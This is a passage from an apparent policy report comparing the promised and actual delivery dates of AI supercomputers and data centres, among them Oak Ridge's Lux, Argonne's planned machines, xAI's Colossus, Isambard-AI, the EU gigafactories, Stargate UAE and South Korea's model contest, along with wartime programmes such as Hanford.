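| 16 November 2026 | Lux opens to scientific users | 385 |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gives the promised date for Lux as "2026" in its summary but "early 2026" in its text. Lux met the 2026 date but missed "early 2026" by about 230 days. The department had also said "deployed", which could mean installed but not yet open. Lux was still under construction in July, so it missed the early date on that reading too.

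Neither the laboratory nor AMD has published the date the hardware arrived. In July, AMD expected funded projects to start in October, so it presumably had the chips by then or knew when they would ship. By mid-November, Lux had completed the speed test for the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, so most of it was installed and working some time before it opened.

The date the servers reached Oak Ridge would help explain the delay. Arrival in spring would mean the laboratory spent months on installation, cooling or software, while arrival in September would probably mean a supply problem. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calls a slip of a few months "hardly unusual" for a machine of this size but gives no cause. In June 2025 AMD launched the MI355X GPUs that Lux uses, so an unfinished chip design did not cause the delay, though AMD may still have been short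 of the chips.

Lux doesn't seem to have changed in size, at least since June 2026. The original announcement didn't include a GPU count. In both June and November, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs the laboratory's largest computers, listed more than 4,000 GPUs in more than 500 servers. TechRadar checked this by dividing the machine's stated peak speed by the speed of one chip and got about 4,030 GPUs.

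Lux ranked 14th on the Top500, at about a sixth of Frontier's speed. The ranking measures speed at high-precision arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations. AI training can use much less precise numbers, which Lux is designed to process quickly, so its ranking understates its value for AI.

### Oracle's unexplained exit

Oracle was originally a partner in Lux. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility announced that the machine would "leverage the Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", and TechInformed listed Oracle's cloud business among Lux's developers. When Lux opened, AMD named only itself, HPE, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Energy Department.

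The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood writes that all references to Oracle "were quietly dropped around early 2026", but he gives no reason. Newer descriptions of Lux did leave the company out, but the laboratory's original announcement still named Oracle in March 2026, and the computing facility's version still did in late July.

Oracle's role may have been to run the machine or to provide software for sharing it between customers. The computing facility now operates Lux itself and assigns work with Slurm, which is common on scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which is common in commercial clouds. If Oracle was supposed to handle this, Oak Ridge had to find a replacement at about the time Lux was due, which could explain part of the delay. Oracle may instead have left because the project was already late, or its role may have been too small to matter.

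### Half for science and half for paying users

The computing facility measures time on Lux in node-hours. A node-hour is one server with eight GPUs running for an hour. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what 500 servers could provide running continuously. The remainder presumably allows for maintenance and gaps between jobs.

Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users. The Genesis half is equivalent to about 1,600 GPUs running continuously, which is a better measure of what public researchers gain than the headline figure of 4,000. If the programme's 297 first-year projects shared it equally, each would get about two-thirds of a server, but the laboratory can give a few projects much more. AMD has named three projects that will use Lux, on fusion power plants, new materials and water forecasting.

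AMD will use part of the paid half to develop and test its products, and will offer some of its reserved time to other companies and public bodies. A customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, a fifth of all the paid time in that period. That minimum suits a company training a large model, but a small university group would need to join with others.

Accounts of AMD's rights differ slightly. The Vanguard USA, citing the laboratory, reports that the half not used by Genesis will be available to AMD, while the computing facility describes that half as paid access for public and private partners. Lockwood believes AMD buys its time at a price that covers the laboratory's costs. If he is right, AMD pays to use a machine it helped pay for.

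Nobody outside the partnership can yet judge whether the government got a good price. The "more than $1 billion" in the department's announcement covers both Lux and a much larger computer, Discovery, and combines public and private money. TechRadar repeats a report that HPE contributed $37 million in kind, but AMD's share isn't public.

The Genesis half comes to 14 million GPU-hours a year, which would cost $42 million to rent at an assumed commercial price of $3 per GPU-hour. If the government's yearly share of the cost of Lux, including electricity and staff, is well below that, the arrangement is good value. If its share is close to $42 million, the department could have rented the time and perhaps started sooner.

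The partnership has other benefits that a rental price leaves out. AMD's engineers have a strong reason to make Lux work well, because potential customers will judge the company's chips by it. Scientists can also use Frontier's existing data store, so they can run a simulation on one machine and train a model on the results with the other. However, half of the public laboratory's new computer is committed elsewhere, even if demand from Genesis grows. The partners have not published any terms that would let the government take back computing time in an emergency.

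Lux also has the same security controls as Frontier, which saved Oak Ridge from designing new ones. These controls allow export-controlled data but not yet protected health information, so some medical projects will have to wait until the facility adds stronger controls.

### Why Discovery will take longer

The department announced Discovery on the same day as Lux, for the same laboratory and with the same two main suppliers. It bought Discovery through a traditional competition and expects delivery in 2028, 26 to 38 months after the announcement. Lux took less than 13 months. Most of this difference is due to something other than co-investment.

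Lux uses chips that AMD was already selling. Discovery will use AMD's MI430X GPUs and a new generation of AMD CPUs, neither of which was available when the department announced the machine. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*, reports that a European supercomputer with the same GPUs is due in the second half of 2027. If that is roughly when AMD can supply the GPUs in quantity, Discovery could hardly have arrived within 20 months of its announcement, whatever the contract.

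Discovery is also far larger than Lux. The department expects it to be much faster than Frontier, which is about six times as fast as Lux on the Top500 test. A machine of that size needs more power, cooling and testing, and its buyers want the newest chips because scientists will use it for years. Lux could use equipment and staff the laboratory already had.

Co-investment may still have saved time before construction. If an ordinary purchase of Lux had taken as long as the Defense Department's large stand-alone contracts typically do, the machine might have arrived seven to eleven months later. The time the partners spent negotiating before October 2025, which they have not disclosed, would have to be subtracted from that saving. The saving could be larger if the alternative was to wait for Congress to fund a new machine.

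Measuring from an announcement also makes the traditional route look faster than it is. Oak Ridge invited proposals for Discovery in 2024, more than a year before the department announced the winner. Buying two machines of similar size, both with existing chips, under different contracts would be a better test of co-investment, but the department hasn't done that.

### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

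On 28 October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, announced two supercomputers with NVIDIA and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, with delivery in 2026. NVIDIA (2025) expected delivery in the first half of that year. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that Solstice had no date.

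It is unclear whether Equinox is running, but some indirect evidence suggests it had not opened by mid-November 2026. When Lux opened, an Oak Ridge director called it the "first major addition" to the department's computing infrastructure for Genesis, which would be odd if a machine with more than twice as many GPUs had been working at Argonne since June. However, the phrase comes from a press release by AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, and Oak Ridge has its own reasons to want to be first. Equinox might also be partly installed or open to a few testers.

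If Equinox had not opened by the start of December, it was at least five months behind NVIDIA's date but could still meet the department's looser one. Oracle had also promised researchers immediate access to its existing cloud computers. That was a sensible way to let them start work while the new machines were being built, though the partners did not say in their announcement how much computing time it covered.

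The larger project became harder to follow in July 2026, when Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center". *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center would have 100,000 GPUs and NVIDIA as its anchor partner. Argonne estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months.

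This may be Solstice under another name, since the laboratory, number of GPUs and chip supplier are the same, and Argonne seems unlikely to have planned two such machines at once. But Smith's article mentions neither Solstice nor Oracle, so the link is unconfirmed. Argonne was also looking for one or more partners to finance and build the infrastructure, which readers of the 2025 announcement might have assumed Oracle would do.

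If the projects are the same, Solstice was at an earlier stage than its announcement suggested. Argonne published the request for information 266 days after announcing Solstice, with replies due on 21 August. Such a request comes before a request for offers and lets officials find out who is interested and on what terms, but nobody can win a contract by answering it. Even if work had begun the day after replies were due, the 18 months would have run until February 2028. Argonne would then have had to decide whether to keep the Blackwell chips planned in 2025 or order newer ones.

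### Who would lend $6 billion?

Six billion dollars over 18 months is about $4 billion a year, or roughly half the 2026 budget of the department's Office of Science. Congress is unlikely to add that much for one computer, especially after both chambers rejected the much smaller request for Genesis. Private finance could avoid the wait for an appropriation, but investors will want to know who will pay them back.

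Suppose that $6 billion paid for all 100,000 GPUs, and investors wanted their money back within five years. The centre would have to earn $1.2 billion a year. If it followed the Lux model and gave half its computing time to science for free, the other 50,000 GPUs would each have to earn about $2.74 an hour, all year, with no idle time. That is close to the $3 rental price assumed for Lux, and it doesn't cover electricity, staff or interest. The real cost could be higher, since $6 billion is Argonne's minimum for the first phase alone.

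The arrangement at Oak Ridge may therefore be difficult to repeat on this scale unless the government pays for its half or accepts a smaller share. Argonne seems aware of this, because it also asked who might reserve or co-fund capacity, including groups of universities and medical centres. Firm orders from these customers would make it easier to borrow. But collecting them takes time, so even if the project avoided the federal budget calendar, it could be delayed by the budgets of dozens of hospitals and universities.

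### How xAI built faster

xAI's plan for a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, became public in June 2024. In early September, its owner Elon Musk announced that the centre, called Colossus, was online with 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs and had taken 122 days "from start to finish". The company says it doubled the number of GPUs in another 92 days. Musk had reportedly told investors to expect the machine in autumn 2025, so on his account it was about a year early.

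Outside estimates suggest the machine was smaller at first. When Musk said in July 2024 that training had begun, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the site had enough power for about 32,000 of the GPUs. In January 2026, Musk said that a second site, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies satellite images of data centres, estimated that it then had cooling for only about 350 megawatts.

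These estimates differ mainly on how much of each site was working on a given date. Even 32,000 GPUs at Colossus within two months of the plan becoming public would be eight times as many as Lux has. The 122 days started about a month before the public announcement, so Colossus would look even faster if its time were counted from the announcement, as it is for Lux.

xAI had several advantages. It moved into an empty factory, ordered chips that were already in production and spent its own investors' money. It was also the main user, so it could start training on part of the machine while builders finished the rest. A public laboratory has to prepare accounts, security controls and support for outside scientists before it opens.

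The company also avoided much of the wait for grid power by bringing in gas turbines. Local residents and environmental groups objected to the air pollution and argued that xAI needed permits before running them. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the site. The county health department approved 15 that July, about a year after the company says training began. A government laboratory could copy xAI's use of an existing building and standard chips, but it should settle the permits before bringing in turbines.

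### Chips, buildings, power and permits

A data centre needs chips, a building and electricity before it can open. Its owners can arrange all three at the same time, so the opening date depends on whichever takes longest. In this invented example, installation and testing take three months after everything else is ready.

| | New grid connection | Temporary generators |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6 months | 6 months |
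| Building and cooling | 14 months | 14 months |
| Power | 36 months | 4 months |
| Installation and testing | 3 months | 3 months |
| Opening | Month 39 | Month 17 |

In the first column, getting the chips three months sooner would save no time. In the second, the building is the slowest part, so moving into an existing one could save up to eight months. A faster contract helps only if it lets the partners start the slowest part earlier.

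Chip supply depends on fast memory and a specialised assembly process as well as on the factories that make the processors. A few companies provide most of the memory and assembly. When chips are scarce, suppliers decide how many each customer gets, and a laboratory that wants 4,000 may have less influence than a cloud company that wants half a million. Having the chipmaker as a co-investor should help, since it then has its own reasons to deliver.

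AI servers are heavy and run hot, and the newest ones often need liquid cooling. Lux uses liquid cooling, and Oak Ridge already had experience with it from Frontier. A site without the right pipes, pumps and floors needs major building work even if it has plenty of space.

Power is often the hardest part of building the biggest sites. If each GPU and its share of the servers and cooling uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, Lux needs about 6 to 8 megawatts, Equinox 15 to 20 and Solstice 150 to 200. A laboratory that already powers Frontier can probably find room for Lux. Solstice would use about as much electricity as a small city, and the utility would have to study whether the grid could supply it without affecting other customers. The site might then need a new substation, whose large transformers can take years to arrive.

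Permits protect people outside the deal, such as neighbours who breathe the exhaust from generators or use the same river as the cooling system. Federal land or money can also require a national environmental review, on top of state and local rules. An executive order from July 2025 directed agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres, and Argonne presented Equinox and Solstice as consistent with the order when it announced them. The order can shorten a federal review, but it can't make a utility build a substation faster or settle a dispute over a county air permit.

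### Data centres on federal land

The Energy Department owns large sites with few neighbours, and some have power lines left from old nuclear programmes. In April 2025, it named 16 possible locations for AI data centres and asked developers for ideas. It wanted construction to start by the end of that year and the first centres to operate by the end of 2027. In July, it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

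Choosing the sites took less than four months. The department began inviting proposals from developers that autumn, which left almost no time to choose a company, agree on a lease and start building before January. The Air Force also offered land at five bases in October 2025. It is unclear how many of these offers have become signed leases.

A lease would settle who can use the land and on what terms. The developer would still have to raise money, order chips and arrange power, much as on private land. Federal sites may have an advantage where the government can offer spare grid capacity or has already studied the site's environment. But some former nuclear sites have contaminated ground, which builders have to avoid or wait for the government to clean up.

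The government also has to decide whether it wants only rent from its tenants or also computing time for scientists. If a lease reserved part of the machine for public research, as the Lux agreement does, developers would probably want lower rent or a longer term in return.

### Promised and actual dates

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Project | Announced | Promised date | Actual date or status | Size |
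|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 27 October 2025 | Early 2026 | Opened 16 November 2026 | Over 4,000 GPUs; no number given at announcement |
| Discovery | 27 October 2025 | 2028 | Not yet due | No GPU number given; much faster than Frontier |
| Equinox | 28 October 2025 | First half of 2026 (NVIDIA) or 2026 (Energy Department) | Unclear | 10,000 GPUs planned |
| Solstice | 28 October 2025 | None | Unclear; possibly replaced by the national centre | 100,000 GPUs planned |
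| Argonne's national centre | July 2026 | None | Seeking partners in July 2026 | 100,000 GPUs planned |
| Colossus, first stage | June 2024 | Autumn 2025, reportedly | September 2024, according to Musk | 100,000 GPUs claimed; power for about 32,000 in July 2024, by an outside estimate |
| Data centres on four Energy Department sites | July 2025 | Operating by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | Depends on developers |

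## Are other governments faster than the United States?

Other governments are not consistently faster. South Korea had new national language models about six months after it opened a competition for them. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer took 22 months from announcement to full service, about nine months longer than Lux, a similar-sized machine in Tennessee. The European Union announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025 and still had no contract at the start of December 2026. The United Arab Emirates may open a far larger site within 20 months of announcing it, but in late October it was unclear how far the work had got.

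### Isambard-AI opened in stages

The British government announced on 13 September 2023 that the University of Bristol would host Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer for AI research. On 1 November the government committed £225 million and chose HPE to build the machine with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. The original plan was to open it in summer 2024.

The first stage, with 168 of the chips, was working by May 2024, about eight months after the announcement. Researchers could use it while builders finished the rest. The full machine opened on 17 July 2025, 673 days after the announcement and about a year late.

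HPE delivered the data centre as factory-made modules with the power and cooling equipment already inside. Workers in Bristol could prepare the ground while the factory assembled the modules. In a conventional building, much of the electrical and cooling work has to wait for the walls and roof. Modules also made it easier to start small. Even so, Isambard-AI was not built faster than Lux, which could use an existing laboratory's power and cooling.

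The university had run earlier Isambard computers, so it had experienced engineers and a community of users. It also owned a research centre on the edge of the city with room for the modules. A ministry starting from nothing would have had to find both the people and the land.

A second British project went less smoothly. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh as the site for a machine expected to cost about £800 million. After an election, the new government shelved it in August 2024, saying its predecessor had never budgeted for it. The new government revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Isambard-AI was already funded and continued under both governments.

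### Britain's growth zones and memoranda

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the British government promises data centre developers help with planning permission and grid connections. The government named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025. A year later it had named four more, in North East England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

The government's headline figures for the zones were the investment and jobs that companies had promised. Under the six milestones, naming a zone counts only as an announcement. The zones could save a lot of time if they bring forward grid connections, but nobody will know whether they do until data centres inside them open and somebody compares their dates with those of similar projects elsewhere.

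Britain has also signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Three months after the OpenAI memorandum, the Ministry of Justice agreed to give ChatGPT to 2,500 staff. In January 2026, 11 months after Anthropic's memorandum, the company and the government announced a pilot of an assistant for jobseekers on the government's website. Both projects needed separate agreements and might have happened without the memoranda.

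### The EU gigafactories have no contracts yet

An AI gigafactory is a planned data centre with several times as many advanced chips as the EU's most powerful public AI computers. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* dates the plan to February 2025. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and manages much of the budget, expected four or five groups to express interest. It received 77 proposals for 60 sites, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

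| Date | Event | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission announces the plan | 0 |
| 15 July 2025 | It proposes the necessary change in the law | 5 |
| 20 January 2026 | The change takes effect | 11 |
| 30 July 2026 | The call for bids opens, with a deadline of 12 November | 17 |
| 22 October 2026 | News of a new deadline, 3 December | 20 |
| 5 November 2026 | The deadline for medium-sized sites moves to 4 February 2027 | 21 |
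| 25 November 2026 | The deadline for the largest sites moves to 30 December | 21 |

The law had to change because EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, had no adequate legal basis for projects of this kind. National governments took almost five months to agree on a common position. A note from the Council of the European Union (2025) shows that by then they were worried the usual 20-day wait after publication would delay the law until at least 9 February and leave them less time to use EU recovery funds. They therefore approved it in a one-day written vote and had it take effect the day after publication, which saved about three weeks.

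Another six months passed before the call. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) required EuroHPC and the participating countries to sign a joint purchasing agreement, and required the countries to commit their share of the money before bidding could start. Eighteen countries signed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The legal change and these agreements together took 380 days. No company could formally bid in that time, though the Commission helped interested firms form consortia.

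### How shared funding slows the bids

The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, but the private partners have to finance construction themselves. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match them.

The EU has offered up to €5 billion in two phases:

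| | Up to four medium-sized sites | Up to three large sites | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Phase two, per site | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

The EU has committed only the first billion. The other four depend on a post-2027 EU budget that governments have not yet agreed on. A bank deciding whether to lend to a gigafactory can therefore count on only a fifth of the EU's offer.

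Portugal, for example, has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain for an AI gigafactory. In July it authorised spending up to €200 million on computing time between 2027 and 2033, and it expects EuroHPC to match that in the first phase, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). Together, the two contributions would cover a tenth of the roughly €4 billion that the government expects the Portuguese side to require. Lisbon and Madrid agreed in March to study a joint bid, but Portugal guaranteed the site a grid connection only on 26 November, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

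Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the first extension followed a lack of bids. A lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, because bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. The reasons given later are more informative. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the official page for the call, the February deadline is meant to let all member states finish their budget procedures. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that smaller sites had brought in more countries, whose parliaments had to decide according to their own budget years. Opening the programme to more countries thus seems to have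 slowed it.

Some bidders may also doubt the business case. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report, based on accounts from three unnamed participants, that few companies want to rent computers to train their own models. Bidders can offset weak European demand by renting capacity to large foreign technology companies. Open Future objects that this could deepen the dependence the programme is supposed to reduce, though it would probably make the sites easier to finance.

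Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said she hoped to start projects within a year. Diário de Notícias took this to mean that the first large site would be ready in December 2027, but ECO quotes her as referring only to the start of the investments. Operators have up to 18 months after signing to begin operating. If one signed in November 2027 and took the full 18 months, the site would open in May 2029, more than four years after the announcement.

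### Stargate UAE and the wait for chips

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with state investors, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first part of a five-gigawatt campus, and news reports often confuse the two. The agreement on the campus came out of President Trump's visit in May 2025, and the companies announced Stargate UAE on 22 May. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. At the 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU assumed earlier, they would power 100,000 to 133,000 GPUs, about as many as the planned Solstice machine in the United States.

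G42 needed US export licences for the chips. On 19 November 2025, 181 days after the Stargate announcement, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. That is about a quarter to a third of the number 200 megawatts could power, but other partners may have obtained their own licences. By 9 May 2026 the first chips had arrived, and the UAE's ambassador in Washington expected the 200 megawatts "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

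Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a promotional article, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for finishing the first phase. On 27 October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described the phase as expected that year and its progress as unclear. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) also promised an opening by the end of the year, but said the first phase would be 500 megawatts. If 200 megawatts opens in December, the project will be on time by The National's account but 60% short of the capacity those officials gave.

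It is hard to say how much the licences delayed the project. Builders could work on the halls while G42 waited, so the wait added no delay if construction was the slowest part. If the halls were ready early, the wait could have added up to six months. The wait for the first licence doesn't explain why nobody had reported a working system by late October, more than five months after the first chips arrived. G42 may have been waiting for later shipments, or installation may have been slow.

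The war with Iran may also have contributed. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. The National, citing Reuters, reports that the UAE is redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. Each would need its own power connection and backup generators, which would make later phases slower and more expensive.

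Concentrated authority helps mainly with electricity supply. State-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while a US developer can wait years to connect to the grid. The state is also financing new supply, including a $6.1 billion solar and battery project meant to deliver a steady gigawatt. That project is due in 2027, so the first 200 megawatts of demand must be met from other sources. For now, the state can offer quick access to existing power and is willing to spend before customers have signed contracts.

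This willingness matters because costs can rise. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports a cost estimate 50% above the one from spring 2025. A government with its own investment funds can absorb such an increase without returning to a parliament for approval, but it would still depend on the US government for an export licence.

### South Korea's elimination contest

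On 20 June 2025, South Korea's science ministry invited teams of Korean companies and universities to develop their own large language models, with the government supplying GPUs and other support. It chose five teams 45 days later, on 4 August. The US Energy Department took 127 days to select the first projects from its March 2026 Genesis call, though it had to choose far more of them.

The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, 193 days after the call opened. The ministry planned to remove the weakest teams at intervals and give the remaining ones more computing power.

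| Team | First model | Second model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Still competing |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | A.X K2 | Still competing |
| Upstage | Solar Open | Solar Open2 | Still competing |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED | None in the contest | Out in January 2026 |
| NC AI | VAETKI | None in the contest | Out in January 2026 |
| Motif Technologies | Joined after the first round | Motif 3 | Out in August 2026 |

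Naver's exit showed how strictly the ministry interpreted "national". The ministry ruled that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used a component from a Chinese model. It then added Motif through a supplementary call. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage submitted their second models in early July 2026 (Herald Business, *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms*), and Motif followed. On 18 August, Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that those three companies had advanced.

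The ministry was to increase each team's supply from 768 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. If all four teams had the full 768, the total fell slightly, from 3,072 to about 3,000. Eliminating one team let the government give each of the other three about 30% more GPUs without renting more.

*‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (유, 2026) puts the cost of renting GPUs for six months at about 40 billion won per team. That is roughly 9,000 won per GPU-hour, or a little over $6 at an assumed 1,450 won to the dollar. This is about twice the commercial price assumed for Lux, but the teams did not have to wait for anyone to build a supercomputer.

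Some of the models are in use, which makes them working capacity by the definition used here. Herald Business reports that K-EXAONE powers search features on the Korean web portal Zum and has been used in LG's factories, and that Upstage is bringing its Solar model to another portal, Daum.

It is more doubtful whether this is frontier capacity. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests, the best Korean model scored 32 in January, against 51 for the world leader. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, by 이, reports that the scores were 47 and 63 by August. The gap had narrowed from 19 points to 16 in seven months, while the leading score rose by 12.

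But the model that scored 47 was Motif 3, and the ministry eliminated Motif. The index was worth up to 25 of the contest's 100 points. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that Motif received 11.9 of those points and that the four teams averaged 9.48. If the ministry converted the scores proportionally, the three remaining teams averaged about 35 on the index. Every team scored at least 31, so the best of the three scored at most about 42. Their gap to the world leader was therefore at least 21 points, slightly wider than the Korean gap in January.

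The ministry also allotted 15 points to other benchmarks, 35 to expert judgements and 25 to user tests, and the totals were close. A model that businesses and the public adopt may be worth more to South Korea than one with a higher benchmark score. But a government that mainly wants to catch up with the frontier should be wary of dropping the team closest to it.

The date for choosing the final two teams has also changed. The ministry first planned the choice for February 2027, then for the end of 2026, and an August report put it in early 2027.

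### Dates and scale

An export licence isn't quite a security approval, but it is the closest equivalent for the UAE project.

| Milestone | Isambard-AI | EU gigafactories | Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | South Korean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 13 September 2023 | February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 20 June 2025 |
| Signature | Not public; builder named 1 November 2023 | None | Not public | Not public; teams chosen 4 August 2025 |
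| Money committed | 1 November 2023 | €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion by July 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| Security approval | Not public | None | Export licence for G42, 19 November 2025 | Not public |
| First use | 2024, on the first 168 chips | None | Unconfirmed in late October 2026 | Models presented 30 December 2025; public first-use date unclear |
| Full capacity | 17 July 2025 | No date | Due by the end of 2026 | Final two teams due in early 2027 |
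| Scale | 5,448 chips, about 5 MW | Up to seven sites, tens of thousands of chips each | Power for 100,000 to 133,000 GPUs | About 1,000 rented GPUs per team |

### What might explain the differences

A country's political system is a poor guide to how fast it can build. South Korea and Britain are both democracies, and both had something working within eight months. The UAE's rulers can move land, power and money with few domestic obstacles, yet their project depended on an official in Washington. Speed also varied within Britain, which produced both Isambard-AI and the stop-start project in Edinburgh.

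Size does not explain the differences in speed well, although the two smallest efforts produced results soonest. Stargate's first phase would use about 40 times as much power as Isambard-AI, yet it will have taken almost three months less if it opens by the end of 2026. Isambard-AI also took much longer than Lux, a machine of similar size. xAI's Colossus was larger than both and took less time.

Ready sites and power explain these exceptions better. Lux and Colossus went into existing buildings, South Korea rented GPUs, and the UAE could direct power to a site of its choice. Bristol had land and expertise but still needed a new data centre. A lack of ready sites cannot explain the EU's delay so far, because no consortium has reached the stage of needing one.

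The EU has trouble funding gigafactories because each one needs the EU, at least one national government and private investors to commit money at about the same time. By contrast, a single government funded Isambard-AI, and a single government rents the GPUs the Korean teams use. The number of parties paying seems to affect how long it takes to sign a deal, while the site and power supply seem to affect how long it takes to build afterwards. The American cases fit this pattern reasonably well, but the pattern is partly based on them, so they are not an independent test.

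Four cases can't settle the question, because they differ in size, purpose, funding and political system, and almost any explanation would fit one of them. Isambard-AI, which represents Britain here, is also a finished project, and choosing Edinburgh instead would have made the country look slow. South Korea's contest timed the training of models rather than the construction of a data centre. A fairer test would compare several sites of similar size within one country, some with a single public funder and others with many. Some gigafactory bids involve one country and others several, so they could eventually provide part of this test if EuroHPC publishes when each consortium secured its money, signed and opened.

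## How quickly did wartime and emergency programmes deliver?

The chemical company DuPont agreed to build reactors for the US atomic bomb project in December 1942, and the first was running 21 months later. American factories made about 230 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 750,000 in 1945. In 2020, US regulators authorised a COVID-19 vaccine 210 days after the government announced its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator plan aimed to field thousands of drones within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. The first three programmes started from existing research, and the government took on financial risks that companies would not have accepted alone.

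The table uses the report's six milestones, with safety approval in place of security approval.

| Milestone | Hanford's first reactor | Synthetic rubber | First US COVID-19 vaccine | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | None; the project was secret | No single date | 15 May 2020 | August 2023 |
| Signature | 21 December 1942 | 26 March 1942, agreement on a common recipe | 22 July 2020, Pfizer's purchase contract | Many contracts |
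| Money committed | 28 December 1942 | No single date | 22 July 2020 | No single date |
| Safety approval | No outside regulator | No outside regulator | 11 December 2020 | Not public |
| First use | 26 September 1944 | 31 March 1943, first shipment from the largest plant | 14 December 2020 | Date not public |
| Full capacity | 4 February 1945 | 1945 | Behind target in January 2021 | Missed in August 2025 |

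### DuPont started work on a letter

Supporters of a crash programme for AI often cite the Manhattan Project as a model. The project needed plutonium for one type of bomb, and making it in quantity required nuclear reactors, which nobody had yet built. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge, wanted DuPont because it designed and built its own chemical plants. On 3 October 1942, the company agreed to design and build a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It hesitated to take on the reactors as well. DuPont's engineers thought regular production might be possible in 1945, but that the odds were poor, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*.

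Groves sent DuPont a letter of intent for the larger job on 1 December. The next day, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor for a few minutes while a DuPont manager watched. On 16 December the company's executive committee decided to take the job, and the two sides completed a letter contract on 21 December, according to *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal*, a history of US plutonium reactors.

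A letter contract lets a company start work before the two sides have negotiated all the terms. US agencies can still use one, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Letter Contracts*. For DuPont, a memorandum describing the full scope of the work followed only in September 1943, about nine months after the letter, according to the B Reactor Museum Association. If DuPont had waited for that memorandum and then worked at the same pace, the first reactor would have reached full power in about November 1945, after the war ended.

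The disadvantage is that the government loses bargaining power once work has begun, because changing companies would waste time and money. That mattered less with DuPont, which was not trying to make a profit.

The government paid DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $100 million and agrees to a fee of $6 million. If the job ends up costing $200 million, the government pays $206 million. The company still earns $6 million, whereas a fee of 6% of the cost would have risen to $12 million. A fixed fee therefore doesn't reward the company for overspending, but it gives the company little financial reason to control costs. A fixed price would provide that reason, but nobody could sensibly set one for a kind of factory that had never been built.

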